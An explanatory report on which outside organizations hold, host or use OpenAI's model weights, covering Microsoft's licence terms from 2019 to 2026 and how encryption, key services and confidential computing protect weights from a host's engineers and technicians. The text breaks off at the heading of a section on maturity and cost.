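# Outside organizations that hold or host OpenAI's model weights

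## What model weights are, and four kinds of outside access to them

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, depends on other organizations' computers to train and run its models. Microsoft, a major shareholder, has a license to the models and runs them on Azure, its cloud-computing service. Amazon, which owns the largest rival cloud, has a partnership with OpenAI. Oracle and other companies take part in Stargate, a program to build data centers for OpenAI. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. The Department of War (as the US Department of Defense now calls itself) uses OpenAI's models on its networks.

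All of these organizations employ people who work near the models but do not work for OpenAI. OpenAI has published several accounts of how it guards its models against theft. Determining whether those accounts cover the other organizations' staff requires some care with the word "access", which can describe both a soldier typing into a chat window and a company entitled to keep the model itself.

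### Weights and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer runs the program on text, compares its prediction of each next piece of text with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The model weights are the resulting numbers, stored in one or more files. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as the product of algorithms, curated data and vast amounts of computing power. RAND, an American research institute, defined them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

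OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The program turns a user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights do not change during inference. Anyone with the weights, the code for these calculations and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. RAND treated theft of the weights as so serious because a thief gets the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing, and can exploit it directly.

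An owner can encrypt the weights file on disk, so that someone who steals the disk gets nothing usable. But the program that runs the model ordinarily can't use encrypted numbers. Before it can answer questions, a machine has to fetch the file, obtain the key, decrypt the numbers and load them into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). The decrypted numbers stay there for as long as the model is in service.

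OpenAI contrasted model weights with secrets that can stay permanently off the internet, such as the root certificate of a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, or a cryptocurrency owner's "cold wallet". A model that serves the public has to be on machines that users' requests can reach, and researchers training new models need weights on their own machines too. Disconnecting a machine from the internet leaves fewer ways for a file to get out, but the machine still has to decrypt the weights to run them. Some newer chips can shield the data from the machine's own operator during processing. In 2024, OpenAI described this technique, called confidential computing, as still nascent.

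### Using a model without having its weights

Most people who use an OpenAI model never have a copy of its weights. They type into ChatGPT, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs communicate with each other. A machine that holds the weights receives the text, runs inference, and sends back the answer.

OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for safety. OpenAI (2024) describes the history in its *Comment to the NTIA on open model weights*, a submission to the US telecommunications agency. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full weights. In 2020 it offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead. Selling access helped pay for research, and OpenAI could also adjust that access if harmful uses appeared, which it could not do once others had the weights.

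The submission describes how OpenAI, working with Microsoft, detected state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without ever contacting OpenAI. OpenAI added that a malicious user with the weights can often remove the developer's safeguards, and could train the model further to strengthen a harmful ability.

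OpenAI was writing there about weights that anyone may download. A licensed company or a government laboratory, by contrast, has signed agreements and has a lot to lose by breaking them. But its copy of the weights can also work without OpenAI's servers, so any restraint on the organization must come from somewhere else, such as a contract, the law or additional locks on the copy.

Anyone may have the models that OpenAI has given away, so they raise no such question. They include GPT-2, the speech-recognition model Whisper, the image-and-text model CLIP and, since August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI presents such models as an option for institutions that cannot send data to an outside cloud. The gpt-oss release did not include OpenAI's most advanced models, whose architecture, training data and methods remained secret, according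 to Fortune (2025). The discussion below concerns only unreleased weights.

### Four kinds of access

An outside organization can have a legal right to the weights, possession of a copy, administrative or physical access to machines that store one, or ordinary use of the model. These often go together, but having one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a company may be legally entitled to the weights but never obtain a copy, or its technicians may have physical access to machines storing weights that the company has no right to.

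Microsoft has a legal right to OpenAI's model weights, which OpenAI (2025) listed among the intellectual property covered by Microsoft's rights in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. This right does not establish where the weights are stored or which employees can open them. Microsoft (2025) wrote in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI* that it may use the models within products like Copilot, its AI assistant. It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft has working copies for this purpose, though neither OpenAI announcement describes one.

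Los Alamos is a clearer case of possession. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) set out a plan to deploy a reasoning model, with Microsoft's help, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that the partners would "install" the model there. By 28 August, according to the laboratory's launch announcement (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, a government network separated from the internet and open only to people with the required security clearance. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), as quoted by Teun van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, reports that the weights arrived in locked briefcases.

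Los Alamos is therefore a *holder*, an outside organization that has its own copy of the weights, or a contractual right to one, and runs the model itself. A *host* owns or operates the machines on which OpenAI runs its own copy. A host may have no right to the weights, but some of its staff can reach the equipment. They might replace a failed drive, or have administrator rights over the software that a customer's virtual machines run on.

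Microsoft both holds and hosts OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment built on Azure, where research weights are kept in storage that requires authentication and authorization through Azure. The identity service, Entra ID, is also a Microsoft product. Microsoft therefore operates layers of the system beneath OpenAI's own controls. Whether this lets a Microsoft employee read the weights depends on the protections between the employee and the decrypted file.

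Ordinary use is the most common kind of access and the most limited. GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, had 3 million civilian and military users when OpenAI announced that it would join (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). ChatGPT went live there for unclassified work on 31 August 2026 (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). An officer who uses it to draft a memo only sends and receives text.

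Some organizations that appear to hold the weights probably only use a model hosted elsewhere. In May 2024 Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on nuclear weapons, gave its employees a tool called SandiaAI Chat. Sandia Lab News described it as the laboratory's own instance of ChatGPT in its own Azure "box". The instance is separate from the public service, but it runs in Microsoft's cloud, so the weights probably stayed on Microsoft's machines. Sandia's researchers can also use a copy held by another laboratory on the Venado supercomputer, which they share with colleagues from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

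The Department of War's classified work involves several organizations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety stack. This is OpenAI's name for the safeguards around a deployed model, such as classifiers that check requests and answers. By that description, the department uses the model without holding its weights. OpenAI did not name the cloud.

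In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, to deploy AI on classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply computing environments in which models run, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The department could therefore send a classified query to a model hosted by a cloud company, with OpenAI operating the safeguards, though neither article says which company hosts OpenAI's models.

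### The organizations and the evidence

The announcements about Amazon and the Stargate partners establish a business relationship more clearly than the location of any weights. In an undated joint statement with OpenAI, issued before the two companies' agreement changed in April 2026, Microsoft acknowledged the Amazon partnership. It also insisted that "stateless" API calls (requests the server handles without remembering earlier ones) would run on Azure even if they resulted from a collaboration with Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud at the end of February. The April amendment allowed OpenAI to serve all its products on any cloud. That doesn't show that OpenAI has deployed a model on Amazon's machines, but any model that runs there must have its weights there.

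The same reasoning applies to Stargate. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* put the infrastructure plan OpenAI had announced with the Japanese investor SoftBank at $500 billion, and the joint statement with Microsoft lists Stargate as a source of computing power outside Azure. Any data center in the program that trains or runs an OpenAI model has to load its weights. These announcements do not establish who operates the machines, and so whose staff could reach the weights.

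| Organization | Kind of access | Date announced | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Legal right; machines; probably a copy | Weights listed among its rights 28 October 2025, licence amended 27 April 2026; Azure research environment described 5 June 2024 | Right and machines documented by OpenAI and OpenAI; separate working copy inferred |
| Amazon | Machines | Any-cloud permission 27 April 2026 | Permission documented by OpenAI; weights on Amazon's machines inferred |
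| Oracle and the Stargate partners | Machines | Stargate, 21 January 2025 | Program documented by Microsoft; each partner's access to weights inferred |
| Los Alamos | Copy; machines; use | 30 January 2025; in operation by 28 August 2025 | Installation and use documented by Los Alamos National Laboratory; extent of staff access to the file inferred |
| Department of War | Use | GenAI.mil, 9 February 2026; classified deployment, 28 February 2026 | Use documented by OpenAI and OpenAI; lack of its own copy inferred from "cloud-only" |

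### The people concerned

Although organizations sign the agreements, individual people are the ones who could copy the weights. *Partner personnel* are the employees and contractors of a holder or host, not OpenAI's own staff. Four groups matter most, and their jobs give them access to the weights in different ways.

Cloud engineers at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon maintain the software that customers' workloads run on, often remotely. Data-center technicians handle the hardware and may never need to log in to a customer's system. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that weights must not be accessible to "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or to adversaries who abuse their credentials or recruit them. OpenAI listed this among measures that would still require research, investment and commitment, so it is a goal and poor evidence that the protection was already working. The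 statement covers only unauthorized access, so some engineers may be authorized to access the weights.

Product engineers at Microsoft build OpenAI's models into Microsoft's own products. If some of them can access the weights, the licence may be intended to allow that. No announcement cited here gives the number of these engineers or describes their permissions.

At Los Alamos, the people nearest to the weights are staff with security clearances. The government, not OpenAI, grants a clearance when it judges that a person can be trusted with secrets. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. OpenAI has also promised to provide its own cleared researchers and engineers for government projects. They answer to OpenAI and are not partner personnel, even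 when they work in the same building.

In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, a program of infrastructure partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises that no individual or entity will gain the access it restricts without its "direct approval". This could mean that OpenAI approves each person, or that it approves a company by signing an agreement and the company then chooses which of its staff get access. Under the second reading, a Microsoft engineer might have approved access without anyone at OpenAI knowing the engineer's name.

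## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Any permission Microsoft's engineers have to access OpenAI's weights comes from a contract that the two companies have described but apparently never published. The public sources are the companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026, a joint statement issued between those dates, press reports about earlier deals, and court testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May 2026. The announcements are short, and their only sentence about weights is easy to misread.

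Neither announcement contains a term requiring OpenAI to hand over the weights file by a set date and in a set format, so evidence that Microsoft has the weights must come from elsewhere.

### The deals of 2019, 2021 and 2023

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023, according to RCR Wireless News' *Microsoft, OpenAI sign deal to enable restructuring* (2025). With another investment in 2021, the total came to $13 billion. Nadella testified that each transaction had a technology component as well as a financial one.

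When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment on 22 July 2019, it wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this wording and the later versions.

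A licence to pre-AGI technology ends when AGI is achieved rather than on a fixed date. OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI rather loosely for a commercial contract. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under the 2023 agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

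Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI reached AGI. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft could have kept using existing models and risked losing only later ones. On Willison's account, Microsoft would have had to stop running the weights already on its machines. On TechRepublic's, it could have run them indefinitely, though they would have become outdated. Nadella testified that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, which is consistent with both accounts.

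Microsoft went from being OpenAI's preferred partner to its exclusive one at some point between 2019 and 2023. Nadella told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which contends that OpenAI abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit, that the three transactions together gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's technology and build commercial products from it, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology itself, so both companies could sell the same models, but others such as Amazon and Google could not.

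Microsoft also received what Nadella called "know-how", the practical knowledge that people hold, some of which is transferred through staff. Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. The allowance is later to become one for every ten OpenAI employees, which would be 500 at a company of 5,000. These employees would be partner personnel working at OpenAI instead of in a Microsoft data center. The testimony as reported does not establish how many Microsoft has placed, or whether any of them can open a weights file.

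### The agreement of 28 October 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft's support. The two companies reached a non-binding agreement in September 2025 and announced the definitive one on 28 October. The deal left Microsoft with roughly 27 percent of the new corporation. The AGI cut-off had been a "sore point" for Microsoft, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), and most of the new licence terms relate to it.

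Microsoft's rights to models and products now run until the end of 2032 and include models made after AGI. OpenAI attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to these later models without defining the phrase. It might mean classifiers that Microsoft has to run, or limits on which of its staff may handle the weights. The announcement does not make clear who decides what is appropriate.

If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent expert panel must now verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or publish the definition it would use, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion test still applies.

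Microsoft's rights to "Research IP", the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, end earlier than its rights to the models. The research rights last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. The methods presumably include ways of preparing training data or of rewarding a model for good reasoning.

Then comes the sentence about weights. OpenAI listed several things that Research IP "does not include":

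- model architecture, the design of the network through which the numbers pass
- model weights
- inference code, the program that runs the model
- fine-tuning code, the program that trains a finished model further
- anything related to data-center hardware and software

The sentence ends with a clause under which Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". The exclusion therefore works in Microsoft's favor, because it keeps the weights out of Research IP, the category that expires early. No separate end date appears for the items on the list, but they presumably share the 2032 term for models, since a right to a model without its weights or code would be worth very little.

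Apart from computing power, the list includes everything a holder needs to run a model and, with the fine-tuning code, to change its behavior. Microsoft's right therefore goes well beyond buying answers generated on OpenAI's servers.

Press summaries have misreported this sentence in opposite directions. TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) reported that Microsoft's research IP rights "exclude model weights" and code, but omitted the clause in which Microsoft keeps its rights to both. The digest added that Microsoft could build competing systems with "non-research IP", but didn't explain that this includes the weights, so a reader could easily conclude that Microsoft had lost them. It also called Research IP "protected" through 2030, which wrongly suggests that Microsoft can't use the methods during the period in which it is allowed to use them.

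The Decoder made the opposite error in its October 2025 article. The body correctly describes weights and architectures as exceptions "where Microsoft still has rights", but the bullet points beneath the article read "key IP and research rights extended through 2032". That overstates the agreed term of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods by two years, and omits that those rights could end sooner if the panel verifies AGI.

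Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to a limit on computing power. OpenAI described that limit as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so it would have restricted very little then. The limit implies that Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology to build its own models, as well as run it for customers. The only outright exclusion was OpenAI's consumer hardware.

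Microsoft's exclusivity, unlike its licence, still depended on AGI. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft would keep exclusive rights, and remain the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, until AGI. Without the April 2026 amendment, a verified declaration of AGI in 2028 would have ended the exclusivity but left the licence in force for four more years.

### A model that OpenAI uses only internally

The one example of Research IP that OpenAI gave in its announcement was models intended only for internal deployment or research. If OpenAI trains a model to write software for its own researchers and never offers it to a customer, does Microsoft have a right to the weights?

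The answer depends partly on what OpenAI meant by "Beyond that", the words that begin its list of exclusions immediately after the example. If they mean "apart from that", internal models are an exception to the exclusions. The coding model's weights are then Research IP, and Microsoft's right to them ends after 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI. If they mean "in addition", the exclusions apply to every model. The coding model's weights are then not Research IP, Microsoft's right to them presumably lasts through 2032, and only its right to the methods behind the model expires early.

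The "apart from that" reading is more plausible. A model consists of its architecture, its weights and the code that runs it. If all of these fell outside Research IP even for an internal model, calling the model Research IP would have almost no effect, and the companies would have had little apparent reason to do so.

Under both readings, however, Microsoft had a right to the internal model in October 2025. The announcement doesn't support taking "Research IP" as a label for things that Microsoft may not have. The readings lead to different results only later. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would keep every released model on both readings, but it would lose the coding model on the "apart from that" reading and keep it on the other. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason not to release its best models.

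The word "intended" is also a difficulty because OpenAI's intentions for a model can change. A research model that later goes on sale would presumably move into the category of models and products. A model that OpenAI trains for sale and then withholds is harder to classify, and the announcement has no rule for doing so. The announcement also does not require OpenAI to tell Microsoft that an internal model exists. Microsoft could not easily use its right to a model it did not know about, although employees placed inside OpenAI might well hear of it.

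### The amendment of 27 April 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their terms had not changed, including Microsoft's exclusive licence and the contractual definition of AGI. Two months later they amended the agreement and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. The licence still covers OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" and runs through 2032.

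Because Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive, OpenAI can grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*. Until April, Microsoft's contract prevented OpenAI from giving a second commercial licensee similar rights to the weights. OpenAI has not announced such a licensee, but nothing in the published terms now prevents one.

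The amendment also allows OpenAI to serve all its products on any cloud. This lets more companies host the models, and is separate from the non-exclusive licence, which lets more companies hold them. *OpenAI To Bring AI Models To Google Cloud*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reported in October 2026 that Google would offer three OpenAI models in private preview and that Amazon's and Oracle's clouds already carried OpenAI models. Selling access through Google's cloud is no evidence that Google has a licence like Microsoft's.

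New OpenAI products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. A new model's weights must therefore normally be on Azure machines by the time the model launches on any other cloud.

Whether the AGI terms survived is less clear. OpenAI wrote that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". From those words Willison inferred that the AGI clause was dead, and he cites The Verge as coming to the same conclusion. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase the same way. But it applies to the payments. Under the October agreement, AGI determined four things:

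| What depended on AGI in October 2025 | After the April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusivity, which lasted until AGI | Gone: the licence is non-exclusive and any cloud may serve the products |
| The revenue share, which lasted until the panel verified AGI | Runs through 2030 whatever happens, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's right to Research IP, which would end early if the panel verified AGI | Not mentioned |
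| The ceiling on computing power for AGI work that uses OpenAI's technology, which applied until a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

Willison and Foley are right about the money, and the exclusivity ended at the same time. But the old AGI clause had stopped applying to the weights of released models six months earlier, when the companies extended the licence to models made after AGI.

Neither OpenAI's April announcement nor the version Microsoft posted mentions the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to Research IP. Because the companies called the result an amended agreement, the terms they didn't mention most likely continue as before. Microsoft would then still have Research IP through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI. The companies may instead have removed the panel and kept the 2030 date. Or the licence may now cover only "models and products", without research rights, in which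 case Microsoft may have lost its claim to models that OpenAI keeps for itself.

The full sequence looks like this:

| Agreement | Exclusivity | Duration | Terms on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | "Preferred partner" | Pre-AGI technology only | None public |
| 2021 and 2023 | Exclusive by 2023 at the latest, though OpenAI could sell too | Until AGI; from 2023 with a test of about $100 billion in profits | None public |
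| 28 October 2025 | Exclusive until AGI | Models and products through 2032; Research IP through 2030 or verified AGI | Outside Research IP; Microsoft keeps its rights |
| 27 April 2026 | Non-exclusive | Models and products through 2032; Research IP not mentioned | Not mentioned separately |

Neither announcement covers what happens to any copies Microsoft has when the licence runs out. Software contracts often require the licensee to delete or return what it received, and the full contract may well contain such a term.

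### What Microsoft has received

Nadella has spoken about OpenAI's technology several times since the October agreement, each time describing Microsoft as already having it. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he mentioned OpenAI's program to design its own chips, "which we have access to". When the analyst Dylan Patel asked what level of access, Nadella replied, "All of it," and confirmed that consumer hardware was the only intellectual property Microsoft did not have. The exchange was about chip designs, but it suggests that OpenAI does in practice share technical material that it doesn't sell, which makes it easier to believe that it has shared weights with Microsoft too.

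On an earnings call two days after the April amendment, Satya Nadella told investors that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it" (eWeek, *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*, 2026). "Access" could mean having the weights or using the models through an API, so the remark adds little evidence about whether Microsoft holds the weights.

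In Stratechery's June 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft trains its own MAI models without help from other developers' models and brings in OpenAI's technology only "at the very end". "After all, we have all the OpenAI IP," he added, and said that some of the performance gains came from a method he called RKLD, or reverse knowledge distillation.

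Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The initials probably refer to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

Here x is a possible next piece of text, q(x) is the student's probability for it, and p(x) is the teacher's. The student writes some text, and the teacher computes the probability of each piece. Training then adjusts the student wherever it gave a high probability to a piece to which the teacher gives a low one. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word adds a large penalty of 0.5 × log 50, or about 2, to the total. A word adds nothing if both models give it the same probability.

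To do this with an OpenAI model as the teacher, Microsoft needs that model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. An ordinary API customer receives the answer and, at most, the probabilities of a few alternatives at each step. Anyone who runs the weights can see the probabilities of every alternative. Nadella's remark is therefore the best public sign that Microsoft's engineers work with OpenAI's models at a lower level than the commercial product allows. It doesn't prove that they have the weights, because OpenAI could run the teacher itself and send Microsoft the probabilities through a private service.

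Nadella's trial testimony, as Piedmont Exedra reported it, addressed what Microsoft was allowed to have but included no account of OpenAI delivering a model. Much of it concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to employ everyone at the company. The offer would have been worth more to Microsoft if it could already run and modify the models those people had built, but that is a guess about motives and doesn't show where any weights were at the time. Musk's lawyers argued in cross-examination that Microsoft had gained increasing access to and control over the technology, and Nadella agreed that access had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

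None of the known disputes between Microsoft and OpenAI was about weights that OpenAI had failed to deliver. Such a dispute would show both that OpenAI had a duty to deliver the weights and that it hadn't done so. The Decoder described the AGI clause as a major sticking point in the 2025 negotiations, but that dispute was about future models. Foley wrote that Microsoft "made some noises" about contesting OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action. That disagreement was about who could sell OpenAI's products.

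Regulators have probably seen more of the contract than the public has. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, studied the Microsoft partnership and published a redacted report in January 2025. The report predates the two agreements that now matter most.

OpenAI's financial documents could eventually show whether it has delivered the weights to Microsoft. In March 2026, Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* relayed a CNBC report on a document for prospective investors. In the document, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft modified or ended the partnership, because Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". An OpenAI spokesperson called this standard legal language. The quoted passages concern financing and compute, and do not show who has the weights.

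In June, OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had not decided when it would list, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, which also reported the confidential submission. A company that lists generally has to make its S-1 public and attach its most important contracts. It may black out terms it considers both commercially sensitive and immaterial to investors, which could include a schedule for delivering model weights.

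## How weights can be protected from a host's own staff

Microsoft's licence determines what the company may do with OpenAI's weights, but it does not stop a technician from copying them, and some hosts have no licence. Whether a technician could copy the weights depends on how the file is protected, and the protections change as it moves from storage to a GPU's memory and eventually to a discarded drive.

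### Encrypted storage and the keys

A developer that rents machines usually starts by uploading the weights to the host's storage system. The host's storage administrators can open that system remotely, and its technicians can remove the drives. Encrypting the stored file (encryption at rest) prevents both groups from reading the weights unless they can also use the key.

Large systems commonly use two keys, one to encrypt the weights and a second to encrypt the first key. The second key stays in a key management service, a guarded program that decrypts data for authorized callers without revealing the key. An employee can therefore read the weights without knowing that key if they have permission to call the service or to edit the list of authorized callers.

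Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, compares three places to put this service:

- The host's own key service is the most convenient. But the host "essentially has access to it", both in the data center and over the network, so its staff could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights.
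- A key server on the developer's own machines, possibly at another cloud company, takes the key out of the host's hands. The developer then has to secure the connection and build a trustworthy server, which is difficult engineering.
- A key service inside a protected area of the rented machine can generate the key there and never let it out. By the white paper's reading, RAND's 2024 report effectively requires this at the top two of its five security levels, which concern attacks by states.

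Knowing that a host encrypts the weights is therefore of little use without knowing who controls the key.

Even the encrypted file needs guarding, because a thief can keep it for years and wait for someone to leak the key or break the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

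### Moving the file to a server

To start the model, a server fetches the weights file over the data center's network, where network engineers can capture the traffic. Encryption in transit protects the connection. If the file also stays encrypted under the developer's key, an engineer who got past the connection's encryption still couldn't read the weights.

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can target such links and intercept the traffic. Machines constantly exchange data during training, so encrypting only the initial transfer of the weights would not be enough.

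On an ordinary server, both kinds of encryption end when the model loads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the weights are then readable in the machine's main memory and on the connections between its chips. Anyone with enough control over the operating system can read them, as can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. In a rented data center, those people are the host's cloud engineers.

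### Administrators and other tenants

A host can use time-limited access to reduce the number of engineers who have that control at any one time. Under this system, no engineer has permanent administrator rights. An engineer who needs to fix a fault asks for rights to a particular machine, a second person approves the request, and the system removes the rights after perhaps a few hours. Logs record what the engineer did. This makes theft harder to hide, but an approved engineer can still do whatever the temporary rights allow.

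The host can also leave its own management software out of customers' virtual machines, which removes a routine way for its staff to get into them. But its engineers can usually still shut down, copy or reconfigure those machines from a control panel, including changing their security settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that restrictions on a host's operators are hard for outsiders to verify.

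Hardware administrators have a separate route to the weights. Servers contain a small management processor that lets staff remotely restart them, update their built-in software and change how they boot. This processor works independently of the operating system, so it can bypass controls the developer has installed there. Guo and Tomlinson list flaws in these processors that have exposed passwords or allowed full remote access. A host that counts only its operating-system administrators will therefore undercount the people who could reach the weights.

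Tenant separation is meant to protect a developer's weights from other customers, or tenants, who share the cloud company's machines. The hypervisor gives each tenant its own virtual machine and blocks access to the others. This can fail if a tenant's software breaks out of its virtual machine, or if a GPU still holds some of one tenant's data in memory when the next tenant starts work. A developer can avoid sharing machines by renting whole ones. But the host operates the hypervisor, so tenant separation alone offers little protection against the host's own engineers.

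### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host's engineers from reading the weights. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. It also disables the debugging tools that an engineer could use to inspect that area.

The developer still needs to know that it is sending the key to a real protected area and not to an imitation on an ordinary server. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the process works like this:

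1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves a small loader program, which will decrypt and run them. It records a fingerprint of the loader, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The host starts the loader in the protected area. The hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software that is actually running.
3. The hardware signs that fingerprint. This signed statement is the attestation. In a similar system described in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the signature depends on keys that the manufacturers burned into the chips, and the server also proves that its GPU is genuine and in confidential mode.
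4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It includes the public one in the signed statement and sends the statement to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back. An engineer who intercepts the reply cannot open it, because the private key never leaves the protected area.
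6. The loader uses the key to decrypt the weights, then encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them inside the chip. In a stricter version the GPU receives the key itself, and the rest of the server only passes along scrambled data.

An engineer at the host could still switch off the machine or delete the encrypted file, but could not read the weights.

That result depends on the loader. If the loader contains a flaw, or code that sends the weights elsewhere, the attestation will only confirm that that loader is running. The developer can't fully trust a loader that the host built. One solution is for each side to build it from the same published code and check that the results match. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or an engineer could start one and obtain the key through the normal process.

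How well the weights are protected also depends on which chips the host uses. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) states that memory isolation on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's GPUs, depends on the protected area of the server's main processor. Someone who broke that protection might therefore expose the weights on the GPU. The draft standard calls for accelerators that can refuse access by themselves.

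Sources also differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe unencrypted data in private memory that only the accelerator can read. The difference may not matter much when guarding against an engineer working remotely, but it matters more with a technician who has physical access to the machine.

Researchers have shown weaknesses in confidential computing when an attacker has physical access to the hardware. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a product is supposed to resist, exclude physical ones. Confidential computing therefore protects better against cloud engineers than against data-center technicians, who can reach the hardware.

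### Maturity and cost

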